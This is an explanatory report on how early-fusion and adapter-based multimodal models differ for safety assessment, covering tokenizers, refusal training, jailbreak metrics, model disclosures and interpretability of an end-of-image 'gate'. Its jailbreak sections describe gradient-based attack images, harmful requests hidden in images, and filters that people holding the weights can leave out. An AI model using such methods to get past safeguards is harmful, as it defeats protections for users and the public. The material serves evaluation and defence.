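# Safety of early-fusion any-to-any models compared with language models that use added encoders

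## Two ways to give a language model images and sound

A multimodal language model accepts or produces something besides text, such as images, speech or video. Each of these kinds of data, including text, is called a modality. Developers build multimodal models in two main ways. For an adapter-based model, they use a small trained connector to join a finished language model to a separately pretrained image or audio encoder. For an early-fusion model, they turn every modality into one sequence of symbols and train a single network on that sequence from scratch. Many early-fusion models can produce images as well as read them, which makes them any-to-any models. That term covers any model that accepts and produces several modalities, however it was trained.

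The choice affects safety because it determines the form in which an image reaches the network and whether the model can respond with an image. Two older systems illustrate the difference: LLaVA, an adapter-based assistant that university and Microsoft researchers released in April 2023, and Chameleon, an early-fusion model that Meta published in 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed both, but the published descriptions of LLaVA and Chameleon are detailed enough to trace an image through each system.

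### Tokens, embeddings and the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process these embeddings layer by layer. At each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Part of each update comes from attention, which computes a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. Attention lets an image near the start of a sequence affect a word near the end.

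After the last layer, the model converts the final running vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of these steps:

$$P(\text{sequence})=P(w_1)\times P(w_2\mid w_1)\times P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots$$

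Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The main network that makes these predictions is called the backbone.

The sequence can hold more than text. A developer can insert extra vectors among the embeddings, as in LLaVA, because the layers accept any vector of the right length. Another option, used in Chameleon, is to add vocabulary entries that stand for something other than words.

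### One photograph through LLaVA

Suppose a user submits a photo of a parked car and asks what colour the car is. The settings below come from LLaVA-1.5, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced six months after the original LLaVA.

The software first scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. This gives 24 rows of 24 patches, which is why *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024) lists 576 visual tokens for this model. Each patch becomes a vector, and a pretrained encoder called CLIP refines the vectors together. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. CLIP's output therefore already carries much information about what the picture shows. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the encoder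 has 24 layers and the backbone has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

The backbone cannot use CLIP's vectors as they stand, because it never learned to read them. The connector translates. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, described, the connector was a single matrix of trained weights:

$$H = W\cdot Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H$ the translated ones, which have the same length as word embeddings. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network, which raised the score on one perception benchmark only slightly, from 1,324 to 1,355 points.

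The translated vectors then go into the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's question. These vectors are continuous, meaning each number in them can take any value, and they need not match the embedding of any word. The backbone, an open chat model named Vicuna, processes the whole sequence and predicts a text answer one token at a time.

How the model was trained matters as much as how its parts are connected. Liu and colleagues first froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. GPT-4 wrote those examples from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Vicuna had therefore already been trained on language, and to act as an assistant, before it received any image vectors. In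 both stages, the training error counted only the answer tokens. The backbone was never trained to predict images and has no vocabulary entries for them, so LLaVA can describe the car but cannot draw it.

This recipe takes little compute. The larger LLaVA-1.5 trained in about a day on eight GPUs, which helps explain why so many variants followed. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 models, describes connectors that compress an image into fewer vectors and others that feed image information into the backbone's inner layers. It also classifies LLaVA as "early fusion", because its image vectors join the text before the backbone's first layer. This report instead uses the term to describe how the backbone learned.

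### The same photograph through Chameleon

Chameleon begins with an image tokenizer, which turns a picture into codes from a fixed list. The usual tokenizer has three parts: an encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a quantizer that replaces each vector with its nearest code, and a decoder that rebuilds a picture from codes (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*). Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192 (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024, *MoMa*), or one code for each 16-by-16-pixel square.

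Before the replacement, each of the 1,024 vectors has 256 numbers. The method for choosing the code goes back to van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. If $z$ is the encoder's vector and $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are the codes' own vectors, then the quantizer picks

$$k=\operatorname{argmin}_j\lVert z-e_j\rVert_2$$

and passes on $e_k$ in place of $z$. In words: measure the distance from $z$ to every code and keep the closest.

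For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the list holds four codes, $e_1=(0,0)$, $e_2=(1,0)$, $e_3=(0,1)$ and $e_4=(1,1)$, and the encoder produces $z=(0.9,\,0.2)$. The squared distances are 0.85, 0.05, 1.45 and 0.65, so the quantizer chooses code 2 and the vector becomes $(1,0)$. A slightly different patch with $z=(0.9,\,0.3)$ also becomes code 2, so later stages cannot distinguish the two patches. At $z=(0.9,\,0.6)$, code 4 is nearer and the result jumps to $(1,1)$.

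Rounding loses a lot of information. Each code is one of 8,192 and takes 13 bits, so Chameleon's codes describe the photograph in about 13,300 bits, compared with about 6.3 million for the raw pixels. The backbone cannot recover details that the tokenizer drops, such as small print on the car's number plate. Later designs have used far longer lists of codes, up to the $2^{128}$ possible codes of *UniWeTok* (2026).

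The model then processes the codes like words. Chameleon's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, and one in eight is an image code. Each code has its own embedding in the backbone (4,096 numbers long in the smaller Chameleon), just as each text token does. Special tokens mark where an image begins and ends, and the end-of-image token matters for how image information reaches the answer. The photograph and the question form one sequence of tokens, and the same layers process all of it. Meta trained the model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of such mixed material.

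#### Why rounding blocks gradients

Developers train neural networks with gradients, which measure how much the error would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. The computation works backwards from the error, multiplying together one factor for each step. For a tokenizer, one of those factors is the rate at which the rounded vector changes with the unrounded one, and *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) identifies this factor as the source of the difficulty. In the toy case, moving the second number from 0.2 to 0.3 didn't change the rounded vector, so the rate there is zero. At 0.5, where the choice switches from code 2 to code 4, the rounded vector jumps and the rate is undefined. Because the factors are multiplied, a rate of zero stops any signal from reaching the parts of the network before the rounding.

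To train a tokenizer despite this, van den Oord and colleagues copied the gradient past the rounding step, as if the rounding had not happened. Because the copied gradient bypasses the codes, they added one term to the training error that pulls each code towards the vectors rounded to it, and another that keeps the encoder's vectors close to their codes. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still teaches this method.

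The gap also matters after training. Someone with the model's weights (white-box access) can trace how each pixel of an image affects LLaVA's answer, because every step from pixel to answer is smooth. A defender can use this to find which part of an image drove an answer, and an attacker can use it to adjust the image. In Chameleon, the ordinary version of this computation stops at the tokenizer. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) starts from this contrast but also presents ways around the gap, so the gap does not guarantee safety. The later discussion of attacks carried by images covers those results.

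#### From codes back to a picture

Since image codes are entries in its vocabulary, Chameleon can predict them as it predicts words. When asked for a picture of a red car, the model emits 1,024 image codes one after another, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels. In *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, Lee, Golden and colleagues (2024) found that a caption took 30 prediction steps and about 3 seconds, while a picture took 1,024 steps and about 160 seconds.

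A large vocabulary alone would not be enough, because the model also needs training in predicting image tokens. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Chameleon's training error covers both image and text tokens, while that of LLaVA-style models covers only text.

Many models fall between these two. Researchers call any system that both interprets and generates images a unified model, and many unified models are built on a pretrained language model. Li and colleagues, for instance, added image codes to the text-only model Qwen3, and *MANZANO* (2025) uses continuous vectors to interpret images but codes to generate them.

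Sound can also take either route. An adapter-based model can attach a pretrained audio encoder such as Wav2Vec 2.0. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) takes the other route, sorting the output of a speech model into clusters and giving each cluster a token, so that speech, images and text share one stream. As with images, a short list of codes loses detail. When van den Oord and colleagues rebuilt recordings from codes, the words stayed the same but the intonation changed. A system that relies on such codes may therefore miss a threat conveyed by tone of voice.

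### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rate

A model trained only to predict the next token will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add refusal training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. The training sets can be very small. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests, paired with eight short refusals in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The harmless examples keep the model from refusing everything. For the same reason, the training data in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) include 200 innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, along with 4,500 ordinary instructions.

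Developers can also train on written reasoning that justifies each decision, or on a preference for one answer over another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared these two methods with training on plain refusal examples in three language models. No method met all three of their goals, which were refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. They caution against treating any of these methods as a reliable defence.

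Refusal training shifts next-token probabilities so that the opening words of a refusal become likely after a harmful request. If all the training examples are text, one has to test whether the shift also occurs after an image that carries the same request.

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a harmful answer out of a model that would normally refuse. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the attacker either transforms the request or changes the system's settings, and a judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple search for certain phrases. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model produces harmful output. If the tester allows up to $K$ attempts at each of $n$ requests, then

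$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{requests with at least one harmful response in } K \text{ attempts}}{n}$$

Both the judge and $K$ can change this number greatly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small language models. One attack, which relied on translation, scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that no refusal phrase appeared, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. When they looked at one model's answers, 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker even though it isn't a refusal.

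Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-0.01)^K$, which reaches about 60% at 90 attempts even though the attack has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, with no jailbreak. Neither of their two judges found a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, the stricter judge found at least one for half of the requests.

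A model's refusal rate and its rate of unsafe output are also separate measurements. When Rando and colleagues gave the smaller Chameleon 80 harmful requests without any attack, it refused 77.5% of them and produced unsafe output for 2.5%. At least a fifth of the responses were neither refusals nor unsafe, for example because the model rambled or missed the point. A weak model can therefore look safe because its attack success rate is low, when it is only failing to help.

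For these reasons, Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison between two attack success rates only if both are accurate measurements of the same thing. This standard is hard to meet when comparing LLaVA with Chameleon, because the two models differ in size, training data and general ability as well as in design.

### Four questions for an assessor

With access to the weights, an assessor can record the residual stream at every image position in either Chameleon or LLaVA. In Chameleon, each position starts from one of 8,192 known codes, while in LLaVA it starts from a vector that need not match any vocabulary entry. Information may also take a different route from those positions to the answer in each model, so the places to monitor may differ too.

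Refusals learned from text may not carry over to images in either kind of model. LLaVA's backbone learned its refusal behavior from text, and training on images then changed its weights. An early-fusion model has no text-only stage to inherit from, but its developers may still have taught it to refuse mostly with text examples. In both cases, a harmful request might arrive inside an image, which the refusal examples did not cover.

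LLaVA generates only text, so a judge that reads text can score its harmful outputs. A model that emits image codes can also comply with a harmful request by generating an image, and the assessor then needs a judge for images. The available outputs also depend on what the developer released. Meta, for example, withheld image output from the public version of Chameleon.

Refusal is a model-level safeguard because developers train it into the generating model. A system-level safeguard is a separate filter, classifier or monitor around that model. With LLaVA, it can check the input image and question and the output text. If a model also generates images, the safeguard can check the sequence of image codes before decoding and the finished picture afterwards. Developers can rely on these checks only when they run the system themselves, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the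 filters out.

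## Establishing which design a model uses

A model's label rarely shows how images reach its backbone. Developers use "early fusion", "native", "unified" and "any-to-any" for different properties, and two developers may use the same term for different designs. An assessor therefore has to examine the model's components and how its weights were trained.

### What the labels mean

"Early fusion" usually refers to the point where text and images are combined, so the survey by An and colleagues could apply it to LLaVA. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a single transformer that takes in text tokens and raw image patches and reserves almost no parameters for images. Unlike Chameleon, the paper's early-fusion models keep the patches as continuous vectors.

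Shukor and colleagues call a model "native" if it learns all its modalities together from scratch, with no pretrained language model or image encoder. Others use the term less strictly. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) presents a "speech-native" model that adds speech to LLaVA's design, connecting a frozen, separately pretrained speech encoder and a frozen image encoder to a small language model, each through a two-layer connector.

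"Unified" describes what a model can do. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by the tasks a model performs, not by how it interprets or generates images or how it is trained.

"Any-to-any" also describes abilities, often ones the model doesn't have yet. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents a model that can create "anything from any input", starting with video. The developer page for a later version, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, lists text, images and video as inputs but only text and video as outputs, and marks audio as unsupported.

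A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the early-fusion models that Shukor and colleagues trained are native but produce only text, so they are neither unified nor any-to-any. The answers to four questions about the design are more informative than the labels.

### Does the model round images to codes?

A model can use one design for the images it reads and another for the images it generates. Emu3, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2024, works like Chameleon for both, with codes for video as well as pictures.

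Janus-Pro, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses separate paths for reading and drawing pictures. It reads a picture through a pretrained encoder and a connector, which supply continuous vectors much as in LLaVA, but it draws one by predicting codes. Peng and colleagues describe the separate paths as a way to reduce conflict between understanding and generation. BAGEL, a 2025 model from ByteDance, uses continuous vectors for both reading and drawing, with one encoder that captures what a picture shows and another that compresses its pixels for drawing.

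A model can receive the same input in two forms. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the backbone takes in sound both as codes from a list of 6,561 and as continuous vectors, one for every 40 milliseconds. The developers first trained the backbone on codes for text, images and sound, then added the continuous encoders.

In mixed designs like these, rounding blocks ordinary gradients only along the route that contains it. Janus-Pro generates images as codes, but it processes input images without a rounding step, so an attacker with its weights can still compute gradients from an answer back to the pixels of an input image.

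### Did the backbone begin as a text-only model?

A backbone that began as a text-only model may have learned to refuse harmful requests before it was trained on images. DeepSeek built Janus-Pro on its DeepSeek-LLM language model, and ByteDance built BAGEL on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so both are unified models but not early-fusion models. Chameleon and Emu3 learned from sequences that mixed text and images from the start.

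The version of the text model that the developers started from also matters. LLaVA was built on Vicuna, which was already a chat assistant, while Janus-Pro was built on a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. An assessor who finds weak refusals in Janus-Pro can't conclude that image training weakened them, because the base model may have rarely refused to begin with.

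Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025 and which produces only text, is harder to classify. Meta announced it as natively multimodal with early fusion and described joint pretraining on text, images and video. But it takes in images through an encoder based on MetaCLIP, Meta's counterpart to CLIP. Meta trained this encoder separately, alongside a frozen Llama model. By Meta's account, the backbone learned the way an early-fusion model does, but it receives images in roughly the same form as LLaVA's backbone.

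Calling a model "native" reveals little about its design, as Alibaba's omni models show. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) calls the newest one "native omni-modal" without describing its architecture. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about its predecessor, whose main network, the Thinker, receives images through a SigLIP2 encoder (a relative of CLIP) and sound through an encoder trained on 40 million hours of audio. The team calls this model "natively pretrained" and says it mixed single-modality and cross-modality data from an early stage of pretraining. Neither statement identifies the weights that training started from. The previous generation, Qwen3-Omni, also mixed its data early, but its Thinker started from the text model Qwen3.

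When a model's weights are public, an assessor can check its design directly instead of relying on a description. A network's weights usually stay close to those it started from, so comparing them layer by layer with the weights of likely parent models can show that the model was built from a text-only one.

### Does the same network produce the image?

In Chameleon, Emu3 and Janus-Pro, the backbone generates every image code and a decoder converts the codes to pixels. The decoder doesn't determine what the picture shows, so any refusal has to come from the backbone.

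In other systems, the language model writes a text prompt for a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3. The generator receives only that prompt, which may not reveal a harmful purpose that is clear only from the conversation. The language model's refusals also offer no protection if users can access the generator directly.

A model can instead pass on its internal state as vectors that people can't read. BAGEL has two sets of weights in each layer, one for interpreting text and images and another for drawing. Both attend to the same sequence, and no written prompt passes between them. The drawing weights start from noise and refine it into a picture over many steps. Peng and colleagues argue that the structure of a decoupled generation pipeline makes it difficult for open unified models to refuse unsafe drawing requests. That seems plausible for BAGEL, because once it starts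 drawing, it is no longer producing text and has no natural point at which to refuse.

Speech can work this way too. In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Thinker generates a text answer, and a second network, the Talker, turns it into speech using the Thinker's internal representations.

A model with a single backbone may still use different weights for different modalities. Shukor and colleagues also trained "mixture of experts" models, in which a learned router sends each token to one of eight sets of weights. They did not assign any set to images or text, but many came to specialise in one or the other, most strongly in the early and final layers. A refusal learned from text could therefore be stored partly in weights that image tokens seldom use, though Shukor and colleagues did not test this.

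### What could an outside filter read?

An operator can always check a system's inputs and outputs. A check between those points can stop a harmful image before it is produced, but it needs intermediate data it can interpret. A text prompt is the easiest to check because an ordinary text classifier can read it. A text classifier can't read a sequence of image codes, but the operator can decode the codes into a picture or train a classifier on them. In BAGEL, the operator could check a half-refined image, but would need a classifier that works on noisy pictures.

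Qwen's omni models allow the Thinker's text to be checked before the Talker speaks it, and *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists safety filters among the outside modules that can intervene at that point. But the speech also depends on audio and visual features that the Talker receives directly, so a text filter could miss a forbidden voice even if it catches forbidden words.

The following table applies the questions to nine models. For GPT-4o and Gemini Omni, "not disclosed" refers to the developers' statements discussed after it.

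| Model | Form of images inside the model | How the backbone began | What produces images | What a filter could read besides the user's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Continuous vectors | Text-only chat model (Vicuna) | No image output | Output text |
| Chameleon | Codes | From scratch on mixed data | The backbone, through codes (withheld from the public version) | Output text, image codes, finished image |
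| Emu3 | Codes | From scratch on mixed data | The backbone, through codes | Output text, image codes, finished image |
| Janus-Pro | Vectors for reading, codes for drawing | Text-only base model (DeepSeek-LLM) | The backbone, through codes | Output text, image codes, finished image |
| BAGEL | Continuous vectors for both | Text-only model (Qwen2.5) | A second set of weights that shares attention with the first | Output text, half-refined image, finished image |
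| Llama 4 | Continuous vectors | Joint pretraining on text, images and video, by Meta's account | No image output | Output text |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Continuous vectors | "Natively pretrained"; the phrase leaves the starting weights open | No image output; the Talker produces speech | The Thinker's text, speech codes, finished audio |
| GPT-4o with image generation | Not disclosed | Trained end to end on text, vision and audio; starting weights not disclosed | Part of GPT-4o, by OpenAI's account; final rendering step not disclosed | Output text, speech transcripts, finished image; image intermediates not disclosed |
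| Gemini Omni Flash | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Produces video; whether one network does so is not disclosed | Finished video; intermediates not disclosed |

### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes an "autoregressive omni model", one that generates its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI trained it end to end across text, vision and audio, and writes that the same neural network processes all inputs and outputs. This rules out the design of older voice assistants, in which one program transcribes speech, a language model answers in text and another program reads the answer aloud. It doesn't show whether images enter as codes or as vectors, or whether training began with an existing text model, since a developer can start from one and still train the whole network end to end.

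Image generation reached users more than seven months after the GPT-4o system card was published. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. This could mean that GPT-4o's backbone generates the images itself, which is the more obvious reading, or that a separate image decoder takes in the backbone's internal state. A filter would have different data to inspect in each design.

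The card also shows why an assessor should record the exact version of a model. In the third phase of outside testing, 65 testers used a version of GPT-4o that produced text, audio and images. In the final phase, they tested the voice mode of the phone app, where the model produced only audio. Both phases tested GPT-4o, but a safety result from one may not hold for the other.

Google has disclosed less about Gemini Omni. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs, and calls the model a combination of "Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". That combination could be one network trained on everything or a language model that steers a separate video generator. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* reported that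 Google had not disclosed how the architecture relates to Veo 3, Google's earlier video generator. Google's claim that it built Gemini to be "natively multimodal from the ground up" is about the Gemini family and does not establish how Omni's video component is built.

The product is also changing quickly. The first card dates from May 2026, and by 5 November Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. An assessor should date any statement about the design and recheck it with each release.

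### Early and late fusion at equal cost

If one design produced more capable models, its effect on safety would be hard to separate from the effect of general ability. Shukor and colleagues, at Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models to compare the designs. The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, which are the trained numbers a model uses for each token.

The early-fusion models in this study use a single linear layer to turn image patches into vectors for the transformer. The late-fusion models first pass the patches through a vision encoder with the same architecture as CLIP's. Both kinds were trained from scratch, which removes the main difference in training history between LLaVA and Chameleon. Neither kind converts images to discrete codes or produces images, so differences between them mostly reflect the effect of having a separate encoder.

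They measured each model's loss, $L$, its average error at predicting held-out text from captions, from documents that mix text and images, and from plain text. Lower is better. They compared losses at equal training compute, $C$, which is the number of arithmetic operations. For an early-fusion model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, they estimated $C=6ND$. For late fusion they added the encoder's parameter count multiplied by the number of image tokens it processes, with the same factor of six. The fitted curves were

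$$L_{\text{early}}\propto C^{-0.0492},\qquad L_{\text{late}}\propto C^{-0.0494}$$

The exponents are small, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by only $10^{-0.0492}\approx 0.893$ for early fusion and $10^{-0.0494}\approx 0.892$ for late fusion, a drop of just under 11% either way. Even with equal exponents, one design could stay ahead by a constant factor. In the measurements, early fusion had a slight lead among small models, and the lead shrank as the models grew.

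The best way to use the compute did differ, with late fusion needing more parameters and early fusion benefiting more from extra data. The ideal ratio of parameters to training tokens grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.053}$ for early fusion and $C^{0.076}$ for late fusion, so ten times the compute raises it by about 13% and 19% respectively. A model with fewer parameters costs less to run. The early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory on the same 16 GPUs.

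Shukor and colleagues then tuned 1.5-billion-parameter versions on LLaVA's instruction data and tested them on five sets of questions about images. Early fusion averaged 47.6% and late fusion 46.8%. The largest gap was on questions about text in images, where early fusion scored 28.1% and late fusion 25.8%. These scores are low by current standards, and the difference in averages is small.

Another experiment is more relevant to why so many developers start from a text model. Shukor and colleagues compared early-fusion training from scratch with the same training started from DCLM-1B, a language model that had already seen more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but could take up to a trillion to catch up on mixed documents and plain text.

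A developer who already has a good language model therefore has a strong reason to build on it. One who starts from scratch can reasonably choose early fusion for a smaller model and simpler training. Developers need a separate reason to round images to codes, usually that the backbone can then generate images the same way it generates text. Shukor and colleagues couldn't measure that benefit because their models produced only text. They also leave open whether their curves hold at extreme sizes and how closely loss tracks performance on practical tasks.

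### What tests of "unified" models measure

Peng and colleagues tested 16 models. The open unified models they name are BAGEL, Emu3, Janus, Show-o2 and Chameleon, of which only Emu3 and Chameleon are early-fusion models. The other three started from pretrained language models. Peng and colleagues treat this as the usual route, defining unification as a process that transforms an initial model, "usually built from an LLM". Most tests of "unified" models are therefore tests of converted language models, and an average over such a group is weak evidence about early fusion.

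One of their main questions is whether unification preserves the safety training of the underlying language model. This makes sense for BAGEL, but Chameleon and Emu3 have no underlying language model, so a poor score for either needs another explanation, such as too little refusal training or weak general ability.

A test of a closed model, such as GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, measures the model together with any filters the developer runs around it. The test can show how safe the service was that day, but not whether early fusion made it more or less safe while the model's design remains undisclosed.

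Matched pairs like those of Shukor and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison than Chameleon and LLaVA do. An experimenter could give both models in a pair the same refusal training and then test them on the same harmful requests. Shukor and colleagues measured loss, question answering and captioning on their pairs, but not refusals.

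## Tracing how image information reaches the answer

When a model answers a question about a photograph, information has to travel from the image positions to the position where the answer begins. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions, so researchers can look for the route by measuring attention and blocking it. Assessors can then use the route to decide where to look for image content inside the model.

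Serra and colleagues traced how image information reaches the answer in six models. Chameleon and Emu3 are early-fusion models, and the other four were built from text-only language models. Of those four, LLaVA-OneVision (a later LLaVA) and Pixtral produce only text, while Janus (the predecessor of Janus-Pro) and VILA-U also produce images. The researchers compared image and text vectors, measured attention, tested which positions carry meaning, blocked attention, and finally replaced the vector at one position.

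### Comparing image and text vectors

The first measure is cosine similarity, which shows how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by both lengths. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ this gives $24/25=0.96$, so they point in nearly the same direction. For $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$ it gives 0, which means they are at right angles.

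Serra and colleagues compared residual-stream vectors for 10,000 pairs of images and captions at every layer. In Chameleon, the median similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10. In LLaVA it began at about 0.2 and rose to 0.5 in the late layers. In Emu3 it also began at about 0.2 but fell to 0. The researchers then used an algorithm to group nearby vectors. In Chameleon and Emu3, every group contained only image vectors or only text vectors, while in LLaVA's later layers many groups contained both.

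Despite this separation, Chameleon's language processing may still depend on what it learned from pictures. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the embedding direction that separates Chameleon's average text embedding from its average image embedding, then removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. Accuracy on following written directions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, by only 2 points on following written directions.

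### Finding the position that carries the meaning

If image and text vectors stay apart, something has to connect them, so the second step was to find the positions that the text attends to. For each image position, the researchers added up the attention it received from all the text after the image and divided by the total for the whole image, including the end-of-image token. Suppose three words follow an image and give the end-of-image token weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, while all the other image positions together receive 0.6. The end-of-image token's share is then $0.6/1.2$, or 50%.

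The test used 10,000 photographs of 100 kinds of animal, each followed by the text "This animal is a". In the smaller Chameleon, the end-of-image token received 40 to 50% of the text's attention to the image between layers 2 and 6, and more than 15 to 20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, its share exceeded 30 to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, the token's share was 10 to 20% in the first half of the network and under 10% after that.

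Attention alone would have identified the wrong position, though. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image code before the end-of-image token received 66 to 86% of the attention but carried almost no meaning. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that take in video and sound, where attention to a few video positions jumps in a late layer although no visual information flows from them.

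The third step therefore tests for meaning directly, using a measure called neighbourhood overlap. For each photograph, the researchers took the vector at a given position and found the 30 most similar vectors from other photographs. A photograph's overlap is the share of those 30 that come from photographs of the same kind of animal. If 12 of the 30 for a cheetah photograph come from other cheetah photographs, its overlap is 0.4. The researchers then averaged the overlap across all photographs. Neighbours picked at random would give about 0.01, because there were 100 kinds of animal with 100 photographs each.

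At the end-of-image token, the overlap rose above 0.4 in Chameleon and 0.25 in Emu3 after the first few layers and stayed high. The ordinary image positions held some of this information in the early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10. LLaVA showed the reverse pattern, with an overlap above 0.4 at the ordinary image positions and below 0.1 at the end-of-image token in later layers.

### Blocking and replacing

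Information can be present at a position without affecting the answer, so the last two steps intervene. The researchers blocked a position by setting all attention from the text to it to zero. They did this once for the end-of-image token alone and once for all the other image positions. The table gives scores for answering questions about images and for writing captions, where higher is better.

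| Model | Questions: no block | Questions: end-of-image token blocked | Questions: image positions blocked | Captions: no block | Captions: end-of-image token blocked | Captions: image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (7B) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
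| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

On the animal photographs, blocking Chameleon's single end-of-image token removed nearly all trace of the animal from the model's output (overlap fell from 0.46 to 0.01), while blocking the more than one thousand image positions had no effect. Serra and colleagues therefore call the end-of-image token a "narrow gate."

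Some of the image information Chameleon needs to answer questions bypasses the end-of-image gate, since its question score fell from 0.51 to 0.40 when the image positions were blocked. The gate is even weaker in Emu3. The paper concludes that blocking the end-of-image token hurts both models more than blocking the image positions does, but Emu3's question score fell more when the image positions were blocked. This may be because a caption needs only the gist of a picture, while a question may depend on a small detail.

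For the final step, the researchers ran the model on one photograph, say of a bee-eater, and saved the vector at the end-of-image token. They then ran it on a cheetah and swapped in the saved vector at one layer. To score the result, they compared the model's next-word probabilities after the swap, $q$, with its probabilities for the real bee-eater, $p$:

$$\text{similarity}=\sum_i \min(q_i,p_i)$$

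The similarity between two predictions is the sum, over all words, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the model assigns 0.7 to "bird" and 0.3 to "bee" for the bee-eater photograph, and 0.5 to "bird" and 0.5 to "cat" in the altered run, the similarity is 0.5. Identical predictions score 1.

The similarity reached 0.86 in Chameleon and 0.70 in Emu3. The swap made the new animal more probable than the one in the photograph in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The swap result is the strongest evidence for the gate, because changing a single vector usually changed which animal Chameleon and Emu3 identified.

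### Which part of the design creates the gate?

Janus and VILA-U generate images and were trained to predict image codes as well as text, yet neither has a gate, so image output alone doesn't create one. Converting input images to discrete codes isn't enough either, since VILA-U converts them and still has no gate.

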